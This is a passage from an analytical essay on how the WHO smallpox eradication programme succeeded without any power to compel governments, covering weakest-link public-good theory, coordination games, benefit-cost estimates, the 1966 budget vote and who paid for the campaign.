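# Smallpox eradication without a world government, and which of its conditions could recur for biological and AI risks

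## Smallpox, the WHO programme and the absence of a world government

Smallpox is the only infectious human disease that has been eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, almost eleven years after the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, began an intensified eradication programme. In May 1980 WHO's member states declared the world free of smallpox. The programme depended on work in every country where the virus circulated and on vigilance in the rest, but WHO had no power to order any government to take part.

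### The disease and its toll

The variola virus caused smallpox and usually entered the body through the airways. Fever, aches and a general feeling of illness came first, and a rash followed within a few days. Over about two weeks the rash changed from spots to pus-filled blisters, densest on the face and limbs, and then to scabs, which left permanent scars when they fell off. The most common form killed about a third of its victims, according to the historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). A milder form, variola minor, caused few deaths. It was the main form in Brazil, Ethiopia, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, where smallpox ranked low among health problems. Survivors were immune for life, so the virus persisted in a population only because births kept adding people who had never had it.

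Five participants in the campaign, among them Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, wrote WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988). Their chapter *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* describes an infectious disease that spread slowly. Only people with the rash passed it on, and only to those in close contact with them. Ten to fourteen days separated one generation of cases from the next, which gave health workers time to find an outbreak before it grew large. Their *Lessons and Benefits* adds that the virus had no known animal host and no long-term human carriers. People who caught it without showing symptoms did not transmit it, so it could survive in nature only through an unbroken chain of visibly sick people.

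A vaccine had existed since 1796, when the English physician Edward Jenner found that material from cowpox, a related infection of cattle, protected people against smallpox. By the 1960s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine so that it stayed potent in tropical heat, and one dose gave long-lasting protection.

Estimates of smallpox deaths in the twentieth century range from about 300 million, more than twice the toll of all the century's wars, to 500 million. Manela cautions that most of these people died in places and periods with few reliable records. Industrialised countries had eliminated the disease by the 1950s, but travellers kept bringing it back and governments continued vaccinating.

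The figures for 1967 are only slightly firmer. Governments reported 131,776 cases that year. WHO staff had assumed that about one case in twenty was reported, but fieldwork soon suggested that the share was closer to one in a hundred, as the official history reports in *A Chronology of Progress, 1967–1980*. That correction implies some 13 million cases, in line with the official history's overall estimate of 10 to 15 million a year. The economist Scott Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, gives 1.5 to 2 million deaths for 1967. Together, the estimates of cases and deaths imply a death rate of 10 to 20 percent, well below one third. Variola minor probably explains part of the gap, and weak records may explain more.

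Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories at the start of 1967, meaning that it spread there continuously without being brought in from abroad. More than a billion people lived in them. Twelve were in eastern and southern Africa, eleven in western and central Africa and seven in Asia; the other was Brazil. India reported 84,902 cases, almost two thirds of the world's official total. The number 31 is a later correction. WHO's first list included Lesotho and Swaziland, which were probably free of the disease, and left out Cameroon, Southern Rhodesia and Yemen, whose few reported cases had looked imported.

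### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials distinguish three results of a campaign against a disease: control, elimination and eradication. A workshop at Dahlem in Germany formally defined these terms in 1997, as Dowdle reported in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, and *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the definitions. Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level, elimination reduces new cases in a defined area to zero, and eradication reduces them permanently to zero worldwide. A country that has eliminated a disease must keep up its defences because the infection can return from abroad, whereas after eradication all countries can drop those defences.

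Barrett draws the lower boundary differently, arguing that for an economist, control begins where policy holds an infection below the level that people would reach by protecting themselves voluntarily. Under both definitions, a government can control or eliminate a disease at home but cannot eradicate it alone.

The Soviet Union shows the difference between elimination and eradication. It stopped the spread of smallpox on its territory in 1936 but still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, because the disease kept crossing the border from Afghanistan and Iran. Older documents use the two terms loosely. In 1959, WHO's members wrote of "eradication of smallpox from an endemic area", which would now be called elimination.

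Eradication is also a global public good. Once smallpox stopped circulating, every country benefited, whether or not it had helped pay for the programme, and one country's safety did not reduce another's. No country could have this benefit until transmission had stopped everywhere, because a single country where the virus still spread could reinfect the others.

### From proposal to declaration

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that governs WHO, rejected a global campaign before it accepted one.

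| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1953–1955 | Brock Chisholm, WHO's first Director-General, proposed worldwide eradication. After two years of study the Assembly turned the idea down as unrealistic. |
| 1958 | Viktor Zhdanov, Deputy Minister of Health of the Soviet Union, proposed it again at the Assembly's meeting in Minneapolis. |
| 1959 | The Assembly voted unanimously for global eradication. |
| 1966 | The Assembly gave the work its own budget and set a goal of ten years. |
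| 1 January 1967 | The Intensified Programme began. |
| 1970–1971 | Western and central Africa, then the Americas, became free of smallpox. |
| 1972 | Bangladesh and Botswana suffered new epidemics after the virus returned from abroad. |
| September 1973 | Five endemic countries remained: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. |
| 1974–1975 | Transmission stopped in Pakistan, then in the other three Asian countries. |
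| August 1976 | Health workers contained the last outbreak in Ethiopia, but war and the flight of refugees brought the disease back into Somalia. |
| 26 October 1977 | The last natural case occurred in Somalia. |
| December 1979 | An international commission of experts certified eradication. |
| May 1980 | The Assembly endorsed the commission's finding and declared smallpox eradicated. |

The early votes committed governments to less than "eradication" implies. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958–1966*, another chapter of the official history, prints the resolutions of 1958 and 1959. In 1958 the Assembly asked the Director-General for a study and recommended vaccination campaigns in the main endemic areas. In 1959 it recommended that countries with smallpox organise eradication programmes "as soon as possible". It set no deadline and did not instruct them to report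 cases or contain outbreaks.

Historians disagree about how much happened before 1967. The official history treats those years as a slow prelude. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) argue in *Re-assessing the Foundations* that this history, which several leaders of the later programme helped write, gives too little credit to earlier work by national governments and WHO's regional offices. India and Pakistan ran pilot projects and then launched national campaigns in 1961 and 1962, and Peru and Venezuela had stopped transmission during the 1950s. On either account, though, more than a billion people still lived in endemic areas when the Intensified Programme began.

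### What WHO could and could not do

Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), the Assembly can adopt conventions and regulations and make recommendations to members. A convention needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the states that accept it. A state that does not accept it only has to explain its reasons within eighteen months. Article 21 permits regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease. By contrast with conventions, regulations come into force for every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within a set period. Recommendations may concern any health matter but are not binding.

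The resolutions of 1958 and 1959 were recommendations. The Assembly could have tried to rely more on Article 21, but that article sets no penalty for states that fail to comply, and Barrett found that WHO had used it only twice up to 2004. Members must report each year on what they have done about recommendations, and must supply statistics on disease, but the Constitution sets no specific penalty for failing to do so.

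Article 7 comes closest to a sanction. It allows the Assembly to suspend a member's vote and its WHO services if the member does not pay its dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". Suspending services would have worked poorly against a government that neglected smallpox, because it would have cut off the vaccine and advice that the country needed to get rid of the disease. A majority could impose something on a minority only in matters of money, because the Assembly divides WHO's expenses among all members by a fixed scale. The special budget of 1966 could therefore be imposed on members that opposed it, unlike the earlier resolutions.

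Bhattacharya and Campani describe the legal position differently, writing that the Assembly's resolutions had created "a legally binding agreement", which WHO officials and their allies in governments then used to press for changes in national vaccination services. One of their examples is the Lister Institute in Britain, which at first resisted training a vaccine producer from South Korea and gave way after WHO staff persisted. The case shows that a resolution was useful in an argument, but it is not evidence that resolutions were law, and the wording of both the resolutions and the Constitution suggests that they did not bind governments. The resolutions did bind WHO's own Director-General, whom they instructed to offer help and report on progress. The official history concludes that WHO had no authority over governments "other than that of moral suasion".

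Delegates to the World Health Assembly often had little authority at home. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly, and in 1967 about 80 percent of the delegates came from health ministries. In many countries where smallpox was endemic, the health ministry was politically weak, and a planning department whose officials seldom attended the Assembly decided how money was spent. A delegate could therefore vote for eradication even though the government at home had not decided to pursue it.

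WHO was also small, and its headquarters in Geneva did not control all of it. In November 1967 it had 3,302 staff, including secretaries and short-term consultants. It never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox in any year, with at most six of them in Geneva. The national programmes they advised employed as many as 150,000 workers at times, so nearly all the people who searched for cases and gave vaccinations answered to their own governments.

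Six regional offices stood between Geneva and those governments, and in 1967 smallpox was endemic in four of their regions. Each region's member states meet in a committee that helps choose the regional director, who must stand for re-election and so has reason to keep those governments content. The official history calls the offices "largely independent". They recruited most of the field staff, and in the early years they ignored Geneva's suggestions about as often as they accepted them. Letters from headquarters to a country had to pass through the regional office, and answers took months, if they came at all. During an acute vaccine shortage in Uganda, a telex sent this way took eight or nine weeks. Headquarters and field staff got round the rule by sending each other copies directly.

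Some territories were outside even this loose structure. The People's Republic of China, East Germany, North Korea and the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam were not yet members in 1966, or had no direct representation, and WHO could confirm only later that they were free of smallpox. South Africa had stopped taking part in WHO, and colonial powers represented Angola, Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia. All four of these African territories except Angola had endemic smallpox in 1967, and until the 1970s WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with them about it.

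A world government would be an authority above states that could make binding law and enforce it against them. WHO had a limited power to make binding rules, which any state could opt out of by objecting, and it had no enforcement power for smallpox. Barrett calls the international system "anarchic", which in international relations means that there is no authority over states and does not imply disorder. Individual governments could make vaccination compulsory for their citizens, as Lenin's revolutionary government in Russia did for the whole population in 1919, but no one could impose a similar legal requirement on governments.

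Even so, all 31 endemic countries and territories became free of smallpox, including several at war, several that had given the disease low priority and some that barely communicated with WHO. The question is how the programme secured participation everywhere when no one could compel it.

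## Why eradication depended on the least successful country

A government that nobody can compel will still join a common effort if it benefits from joining. Whether it benefits depends on how countries' contributions combine into a result. The smallpox programme could achieve no more than the least successful country did. Economists have studied public goods with this property since the 1980s.

### How contributions combine

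The standard theory of public goods adds contributions together, so a country that does less lowers the total by the same amount. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when any one person's effort could win a prize that matters to everybody. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 5 units, they get 12 units when contributions are added, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

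A country that contributes less than the others to a weakest-link good lowers the level everyone receives, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on their efforts. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor could stop contributing without any loss, so each may wait for another to act. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods than the standard theory predicts, and worse for best-shot goods. He and Glenn Harrison later tested this in the laboratory and reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) that the results strongly confirmed the predicted ranking when subjects moved in turn.

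In the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett extended the scheme to five types of global public good. Katja Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces the book's table, which is the basis for this shorter version:

| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a group | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
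| Weakest link | The smallest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, but enough countries must join |

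*Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in the magazine *Resources*, points out that one capable country would have reason to pay for the whole defence against an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Climate policy is harder because each country has an incentive to let the others act. For weakest-link goods, the answer in the table is conditional, and Barrett's work on eradication explains the condition.

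### The vaccination threshold

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) combines a model of how infections spread with a model of what governments want. The epidemiological part rests on the basic reproductive rate, written R0: the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. If a fraction p of the population is immune, only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease, and each case leads to (1 − p)R0 new cases. The disease dies out when that number stays below one. Setting it equal to one and solving for p gives the critical vaccination level:

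p_c = 1 − 1/R0

For polio, with an R0 of about 6, the critical level is about 83 percent. For measles, R0 can be more than twice as large, which puts the critical level above 90 percent. Barrett calls the R0 of smallpox "especially low" but gives no number. In 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach used historical outbreaks to estimate it at between 3.5 and 6, which implies a critical level of 71 to 83 percent. The upper end matches Barrett's figure for polio, so smallpox may have been less exceptional in this respect than he suggests.

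The formula assumes mass vaccination with a vaccine that always works, in a population that mixes evenly. Health workers can push the number of new cases per case below one at lower overall coverage by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, and the smallpox programme came to rely on that method. Local conditions also change R0, and dense population was part of the reason smallpox was harder to eliminate on the Indian subcontinent than in Africa.

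Eradication requires every country to reach the critical level. If p_1 to p_N are the coverage levels of the N countries where the disease is endemic, the condition is:

min(p_1, p_2, …, p_N) ≥ p_c

Suppose smallpox dies out wherever at least 80 percent of people are vaccinated. Nine equally large countries have reached 95 percent, and a tenth has reached 60 percent. Average coverage is 91.5 percent, yet the disease survives in the tenth country. That average would be enough if people mixed evenly across the world. Eradication depends on the least successful country because people mostly meet others from their own country, but enough of them travel to carry the infection abroad.

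### Why the last country may not finish

Voluntary vaccination stops short of the threshold p_c even inside one country, so the government has to make up the difference. In Barrett's model, vaccination costs a person c, which includes the risk of side effects (for smallpox vaccine, a few deaths per million people vaccinated), and infection costs b. The risk to an unvaccinated person shrinks as coverage approaches p_c, until vaccination is no longer worthwhile, so coverage in an isolated country settles at p_c − c/(bR0). With an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80 percent. Voluntary coverage reaches 78 percent if infection is ten times as costly as vaccination, and 70 percent if it is only twice as costly.

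The same thing happens between governments. When one country vaccinates more, its neighbours import fewer infections and have less reason to vaccinate. Each country weighs only its own costs and benefits, so they all vaccinate less than would be best for the group. This holds as long as they control the disease without eradicating it.

Elimination changes the calculation. If every other country has already eliminated the disease, nothing can come in from abroad, and the last country can finish the job once and then stop vaccinating. It compares the one-time cost of elimination, E, with the yearly cost of living with the disease, A, which consists of vaccination and the remaining illness. With a discount rate of r, the rate at which the government marks down future costs, finishing pays if

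A / r ≥ E

The last country with the disease gains less from eliminating it than it would have when the disease was everywhere. Suppose that elimination costs each country 100 and the discount rate is 5 percent. While the disease circulates worldwide, each country spends 8 a year controlling it, a present value of 160, so all would be better off with eradication. Once the others have eliminated it, imported cases stop and the last country's yearly cost falls to 4, a present value of 80. Elimination would then cost that country more than it gains. If it refuses, the other countries must keep vaccinating, but it does not bear that cost.

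For this reason Barrett concludes that "coordination will not always suffice", even where the global benefits of eradication exceed the costs. The last country is most likely to hold back if the disease does little harm there or its government gives little weight to the future. Ethiopia, where the mild form of smallpox was most common, fits the model's reluctant last country better than India does.

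Barrett uses Nash equilibria to distinguish four cases in *Eradication versus control*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

- Eradication costs the world more than it is worth. Countries control the disease and go no further.
- Elimination pays so well that every country chooses it whatever the others do. Eradication then follows from separate national decisions.
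- Elimination pays each country only if all the others eliminate too. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which every country merely controls the disease and a better one in which all eliminate it.
- The last country would lose by finishing even after all the others had done so, though the world as a whole would gain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it has a single, inefficient equilibrium.

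In a coordination game, governments need only assurance that the others will do their part. Barrett argues that if eradication were a prisoner's dilemma, it would need enforcement by a third party, which WHO could not provide.

### A worked example with ten countries

Suppose ten countries each gain 10 if all of them eliminate a disease, and nothing if any country fails. Elimination costs each country 3. If all ten take part, each is 7 better off. A country that dropped out would save 3 but lose 10, so none has a reason to leave. If nobody takes part, a country that acted alone would lose 3, so none has a reason to start. Both outcomes are equilibria, although the first is worth 70 in total and the second is worth nothing.

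A government that is unsure of the others must estimate the chance, Q, that all nine of them will succeed. It expects to gain 10Q at a cost of 3, so it acts only if Q is at least 0.3. This sounds undemanding, but Q combines nine separate uncertainties. If each of the others acts independently with probability q, then Q = q^9, and

q ≥ 0.3^(1/9) ≈ 0.875

With 31 countries, as in 1967, the required probability for each of the other thirty rises to 0.3^(1/30), or about 0.96. A government that gives each of the others a 90 percent chance of success would join a group of ten, because the chance that all nine others succeed is 39 percent, above the 30 percent threshold. It would stay out of a group of 31, because the chance that all thirty others succeed is 4 percent.

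In a real programme, the required probability can be lower for two reasons. First, governments' decisions are rarely independent. If the other nine would all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same vaccine and advisers, a 30 percent chance of success is enough. Second, countries finish at different times. Only five endemic countries remained in September 1973, so a government in one of them depended on just four others. If the finished countries were sure to stay free of the disease, the required probability fell to 0.74. Reliable news that a country had finished could therefore encourage the rest.

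If one country's cost rises from 3 to 12, it would lose 2 by taking part even if it were certain that the others would take part. It therefore stays out, and the other nine gain nothing. Yet eradication would be worth 100 to the ten countries at a total cost of 39. If success is certain, the nine can bring the tenth country in with any payment above 2, and they could afford up to 63 between them. A payment of 3 would cost each of them a third of a unit.

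The nine countries should make the payment conditional on results, since a country paid in advance could keep the money and avoid the cost of 12. If the nine pay 3 only after all ten countries have succeeded, the tenth risks the full 12 and needs a 92 percent chance that the others will all succeed to make elimination worthwhile. If they pay 3 on proof of the tenth country's own elimination, it needs a 90 percent chance. A payment of 9 on the same proof, one unit from each of the nine, lowers the tenth country's net cost to 3 and the chance it needs to 30 percent, the same as the others needed at the start. Each of the nine is still 6 better off if eradication succeeds. No authority has to force any country to eliminate the disease, but the nine must agree on who pays.

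### What happens when people play the game

In theory, then, groups can settle on either a good or a bad outcome. Hirshleifer (1985) expected the good one. His correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* considers two parties, each willing to match the other's contribution up to some personal maximum. Every matched level up to the lower maximum is stable, and he took the highest as the equilibrium.

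*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested whether groups reach the outcome that pays everyone the most. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking to one another. In each round, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the players learned the group's lowest number but not who had chosen it.

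About 31 percent chose 7 in the first round and only 2 percent chose 1. One low choice was enough to lower the result for a whole group, and players who had chosen high numbers moved to lower ones in later rounds to limit their losses. By the tenth round 72 percent chose 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group. When the experimenters made high numbers free, nearly everyone went back to 7, but the groups fell to 1 again once the cost was restored. Pairs did much better, and most of those who kept the same partner reached 7 and stayed there. The larger groups had the same incentives as the pairs, but their players had many more people to be unsure about, which is consistent with the arithmetic for ten and 31 countries.

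Later experimenters found ways to prevent or reverse the collapse. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that large groups could sustain higher effort if they began as pairs and grew slowly, and if newcomers saw what the existing members had achieved. In the same year, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper reported that groups stuck at low effort recovered when the experimenters raised the bonus for coordination, and that much of the improvement remained after they cut the bonus. This result is more encouraging than the relapse in the 1990 experiment and suggests that temporary help can have a lasting effect if it gives a group some experience of success.

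Coordination should be easier for governments than for these players. Governments can talk, have years to respond, and can find out which country is behind and send help, whereas the players saw only an anonymous minimum. But the laboratory players all knew what each choice cost the others. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs. There too they find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A health ministry that doubts whether a neighbour can afford a campaign is in a similar position to these contributors.

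### How far smallpox fits the label

Industrialised countries that stopped smallpox transmission at home prevented most of the deaths among their own people while the disease was still widespread elsewhere. Smallpox elimination was therefore not a pure weakest-link good, which benefits nobody until everyone has contributed.

Hirshleifer allowed for goods of this mixed kind. He ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

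X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_Ix_I

Here X is the amount of the good available to the community, x_1 is the smallest contribution and x_I the largest. If all the weights are 1, X is the sum of the contributions. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, X equals the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link case. Between these extremes, the smallest contributions count most but the others still matter. Eliminating smallpox brought two benefits from different parts of this range. Each country that eliminated the disease reduced illness and death, whatever the others did, but the eradication dividend, the lasting saving from no longer vaccinating, required elimination everywhere.

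Home benefits made the smallpox game easier than a pure weakest-link game. In the worked example, suppose that 4 of the 10 units of benefit come from a country's own elimination and the other 6 only after eradication. With a cost of 3, every country able to eliminate the disease does so without needing assurance about the others. If the home benefit is 2 and the shared benefit 8, a country acts once it sees a 12.5 percent chance that all the others will succeed, compared with 30 percent when there is no home benefit.

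Barrett's 2003 model also conflicts with history. It assumes identical countries and has no equilibrium in which only some of them eliminate a disease, yet for decades before 1967 only some countries had eliminated smallpox. The obvious explanation is that countries were not identical. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett argues that poor countries had ample incentive to eliminate smallpox, and that many, including India, tried and failed because they lacked technical and managerial skill. He adds that, in theory, neither elimination nor aid to the countries that needed help should have been vulnerable to free riding, though raising the money proved difficult.

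Most endemic countries, then, lacked the ability to eradicate smallpox more than the willingness. This makes the programme's success less surprising, since outsiders can supply skill and vaccine without having authority over a country. It also limits what smallpox can show about goods that give a country no benefit until all have contributed. The final step still depended on the least successful country. According to the *Resources* commentary, smallpox might have survived if health workers had not isolated the last patient in Somalia and vaccinated that person's contacts. Somalia then had a government that could help, but it fell in 1991, and the commentary describes eradication after that as doubtful.

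### Coordination without enforcement

In *The Paris Agreement*, a presentation on climate policy, Barrett (2016) argued that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination". Climate negotiators had repeatedly treated their problem as a prisoner's dilemma and then relied on voluntary contributions. He recommended additional treaties on narrower matters, such as ocean shipping, aluminium production and electric cars, where a country would want to follow the common rule once enough others did.

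His model was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Because those chemicals also warm the climate, the treaty cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to cut but didn't. *Earth stewardship* (2022) attributes part of this success to a threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. The threat made staying out costly once many countries had joined, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

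The example also complicates Barrett's contrast, because a trade restriction is a form of enforcement by other states instead of a world government. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) found exceptions for treaties on trade and finance and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. States can evidently build enforcement into some agreements, but the threat has to be credible. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that tying trade to a public good produces, at best, another coordination game, in which enough countries must still expect the others to go along.

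Voluntary agreements can sometimes work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved for a simple version of the game that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many, or 200 may be few enough. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual mechanism, in which the members of a coalition do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. The threat of doing less suits disease control, where countries can adjust their efforts by degrees. It would work poorly in the last stage of an eradication campaign, because countries that relaxed their own efforts to punish the last endemic country would expose themselves to the virus. They would do better to pay that country to finish.

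## Who gained from eradication and who paid for it

It made sense for rich countries to pay the last endemic countries to finish eradication. The threat of imported smallpox cost rich countries large sums every year, so they gained many times what they spent. Most of them still gave little, and the programme almost ran out of money in 1975 and 1976.

### What eradication was worth

Barrett puts the gain from eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, taking 1967 as his starting point. The figure comes from the official history and is the sum of two estimates. Smallpox cost developing countries at least $1 billion a year, almost all of it the lost output of people who died. Industrialised countries spent another $350 million a year, mainly to keep the disease from returning.

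The United States accounted for $150 million of that $350 million, according to a study of its costs in 1968. About 14 million vaccinations cost $93 million, and working time lost to vaccination and its side effects cost $42 million. Health checks on international traffic and delays to ships made up most of the rest. The vaccine killed nine Americans that year and permanently disabled four. One vaccination cost about $6.50 in the United States, compared with 10 cents in a developing country. The figure for the other industrialised countries is much less reliable because it assumes a cost of 25 cents per person.

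Barrett writes that India gained about as much as the United States, but mainly from avoided infections, and that elimination added only about $17 million to India's costs. The official history's estimate of India's gain is $722 million a year, nearly five times Barrett's. Of this, $700 million is lost output, at roughly $825 for each death, and only $22 million is India's spending on vaccination and patient care. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on the value given to a life, but both estimates are far above what elimination cost the country.

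### Why the benefit-cost ratios differ

Barrett has published benefit-cost ratios ranging from 90:1 to 450:1. The highest is based on a saving of $1.35 billion a year forever, which at a discount rate of 3 percent is worth $45 billion at the start (1.35 ÷ 0.03). That is 450 times the roughly $100 million the programme received in international aid.

Endemic countries spent about $200 million of their own on the programme. Including that money in the cost lowers the ratio to 150:1. In his 2003 paper, Barrett gave 90:1 without showing the calculation, but the same yearly gain, the full $300 million cost and a 5 percent discount rate produce exactly that number.

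| Yearly gain | Discount rate | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.35 billion (world) | 3% | $100 million (international aid) | 450:1 |
| $1.35 billion (world) | 3% | $300 million (all spending) | 150:1 |
| $1.35 billion (world) | 5% | $300 million (all spending) | 90:1 |
| $150 million (United States only) | 3% | $300 million (all spending) | 17:1 |

Counting only the aid is right if endemic countries would have spent their $200 million on smallpox anyway. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the programme from Geneva, as saying that, with few exceptions, they spent "little more than what they were already spending" on control. Rough arithmetic supports him. Developing countries were vaccinating about a fifth of their people each year at 10 cents each, or about $22 million a year for the billion people in endemic countries. Their $200 million,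 spread over 13 years, comes to about $15 million a year. India spent an extra $17 million, so the additional cost was not zero, but the true ratio is probably nearer 450:1 than 150:1.

The yearly gain is less certain, because treating it as permanent assumes that without the programme smallpox would have kept doing as much damage as in 1967. The number of endemic countries had already fallen from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967. Even so, American savings alone would have repaid everyone's spending about 17 times, as the last row shows.

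### The budget vote of 1966

Despite returns on this scale, governments did not readily agree to pay for eradication. The 1959 resolution had brought in few donations, and by 1965 some delegates were losing patience. A Soviet delegate complained that WHO treated smallpox eradication as "a foster child". The United States supported eradication but opposed giving it a special budget. It wanted WHO to supply only advice and technical help, with equipment and vaccine coming from other UN agencies and voluntary donations.

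According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958–1966*, WHO's Director-General split his budget proposal for 1967 into the ordinary budget, with its usual growth, and $2.4 million for smallpox alone, which the Assembly could accept or refuse separately. A refusal would have shown that delegates were not committed to the eradication they had voted for in 1959.

The extra cost to each member was small. The American share of the $2.4 million was $801,660, and Britain's was $165,210. At the time, Britain was spending an estimated $650,000 a year on routine vaccination, and outbreaks that began with imported cases had cost it $3.8 million in 1962 and 1963. The main objection was that WHO's total budget would rise by 15.8 percent, to $51.5 million. The French delegate, Eugène Aujaleu, argued that WHO's spending should grow no faster than the economies of its main contributors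 and suggested an increase of 5 or 6 percent.

France proposed a lower budget ceiling, with about $1 million for smallpox. Canada, Italy, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported it, even though the Soviet Union had proposed global eradication. The United States offered a compromise with $1.4 million for smallpox. West Germany, Japan, Australia and five other countries backed it, including Pakistan, where smallpox was endemic. Nineteen developing countries, along with Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, spoke for the full amount. A budget needed a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting to pass.

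| Proposal | Total budget | For smallpox | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50.0 million | about $1 million | 18 | 66 | 17 | 56 |
| United States | $50.4 million | $1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Director-General | $51.5 million | $2.4 million | 60 | 26 | 12 | 58 |

The WHO budget passed by a narrower margin than any before it. It would have failed if three supporters or five of the twelve abstaining countries had voted against it.

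Poor states could win the vote because each member had one vote, however much it paid. The United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and France paid almost 60 percent of the budget, and all four had argued for a smaller one. Fifty-two countries paid the minimum, which was $21,320 for all of WHO's work in 1967. The smallpox programme's proportional share of that was about $1,000 per country.

Assessed contributions limit free riding. A country that gives a dollar voluntarily adds only that dollar to the programme, and it may suspect that others will give less as a result. When the Assembly increases the assessed budget, every member pays its fixed share, including those that voted against the increase. For every dollar the United States contributed to the smallpox allocation, other countries contributed two, and for every British dollar, they contributed more than thirteen. A government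 that would not pay alone can therefore have good reason to vote for a charge on all members, including itself.

The method can raise only as much as two thirds of the members will accept. The $2.4 million came to less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries where WHO expected to run programmes. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, for which nobody was responsible, for the remaining two thirds of the international money.

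### Who paid

International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to $98 million, twice the forecast of $48.5 million, which did not allow for inflation. WHO's regular budget, which all members had to fund, supplied $34 million. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the official history's chapter on these years, donors gave $67 million, slightly more than the programme had spent from donations by the end of 1979.

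| Donor | Total, 1967–1979 | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.0 million | Direct aid, mostly to western and central Africa |
| Sweden | $15.7 million | Cash, mostly for India and Bangladesh |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | Vaccine |
| Netherlands | $2.8 million | Cash |
| Canada | $2.5 million | Cash and goods |
| Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation | $1.8 million | Cash |
| Denmark | $1.1 million | Cash |
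| United Kingdom | $1.0 million | Cash |
| Norway | $1.0 million | Cash |
| All others, including UN bodies | $7.3 million | Various |

The first three donors gave almost three quarters of the total. France is not among the named donors. A private Japanese foundation gave more than Britain did, and the Indian company Tata Iron and Steel gave more than West Germany. Several poor countries also gave. Kenya's gifts of vaccine were worth $168,000, five times Australia's whole contribution.

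The table leaves out what each country paid through its WHO dues. At its 1967 share, the United States would have paid about $11 million of the regular budget's $34 million, bringing its total to $36 million. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* repeats a well-known estimate that the country recovers its investment every 26 days, which appears too fast. With savings of $150 million a year, the United States needed about two months to recover its gifts, or three including dues. Twenty-six days would fit savings of $350 million a year, the estimate for all industrialised countries together.

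The endemic countries themselves provided about two thirds of all the money, an estimated $200 million. The share is approximate because the $200 million is extrapolated from the accounts of Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and from patchier records elsewhere. In western and central Africa, governments paid the staff and the United States paid for nearly everything else. American rules did not allow aid money to cover petrol or vehicle repairs. WHO paid for these with small sums from its regular budget, without which the teams could not have left their depots.

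### The value of the Soviet vaccine

The $8.8 million recorded for the Soviet Union's contribution is almost certainly too low. Donors valued their own vaccine donations, at between $10 and $256 per 1,000 doses. The average was $17, but producing 1,000 doses in industrialised countries in the early 1970s cost $30 to $40.

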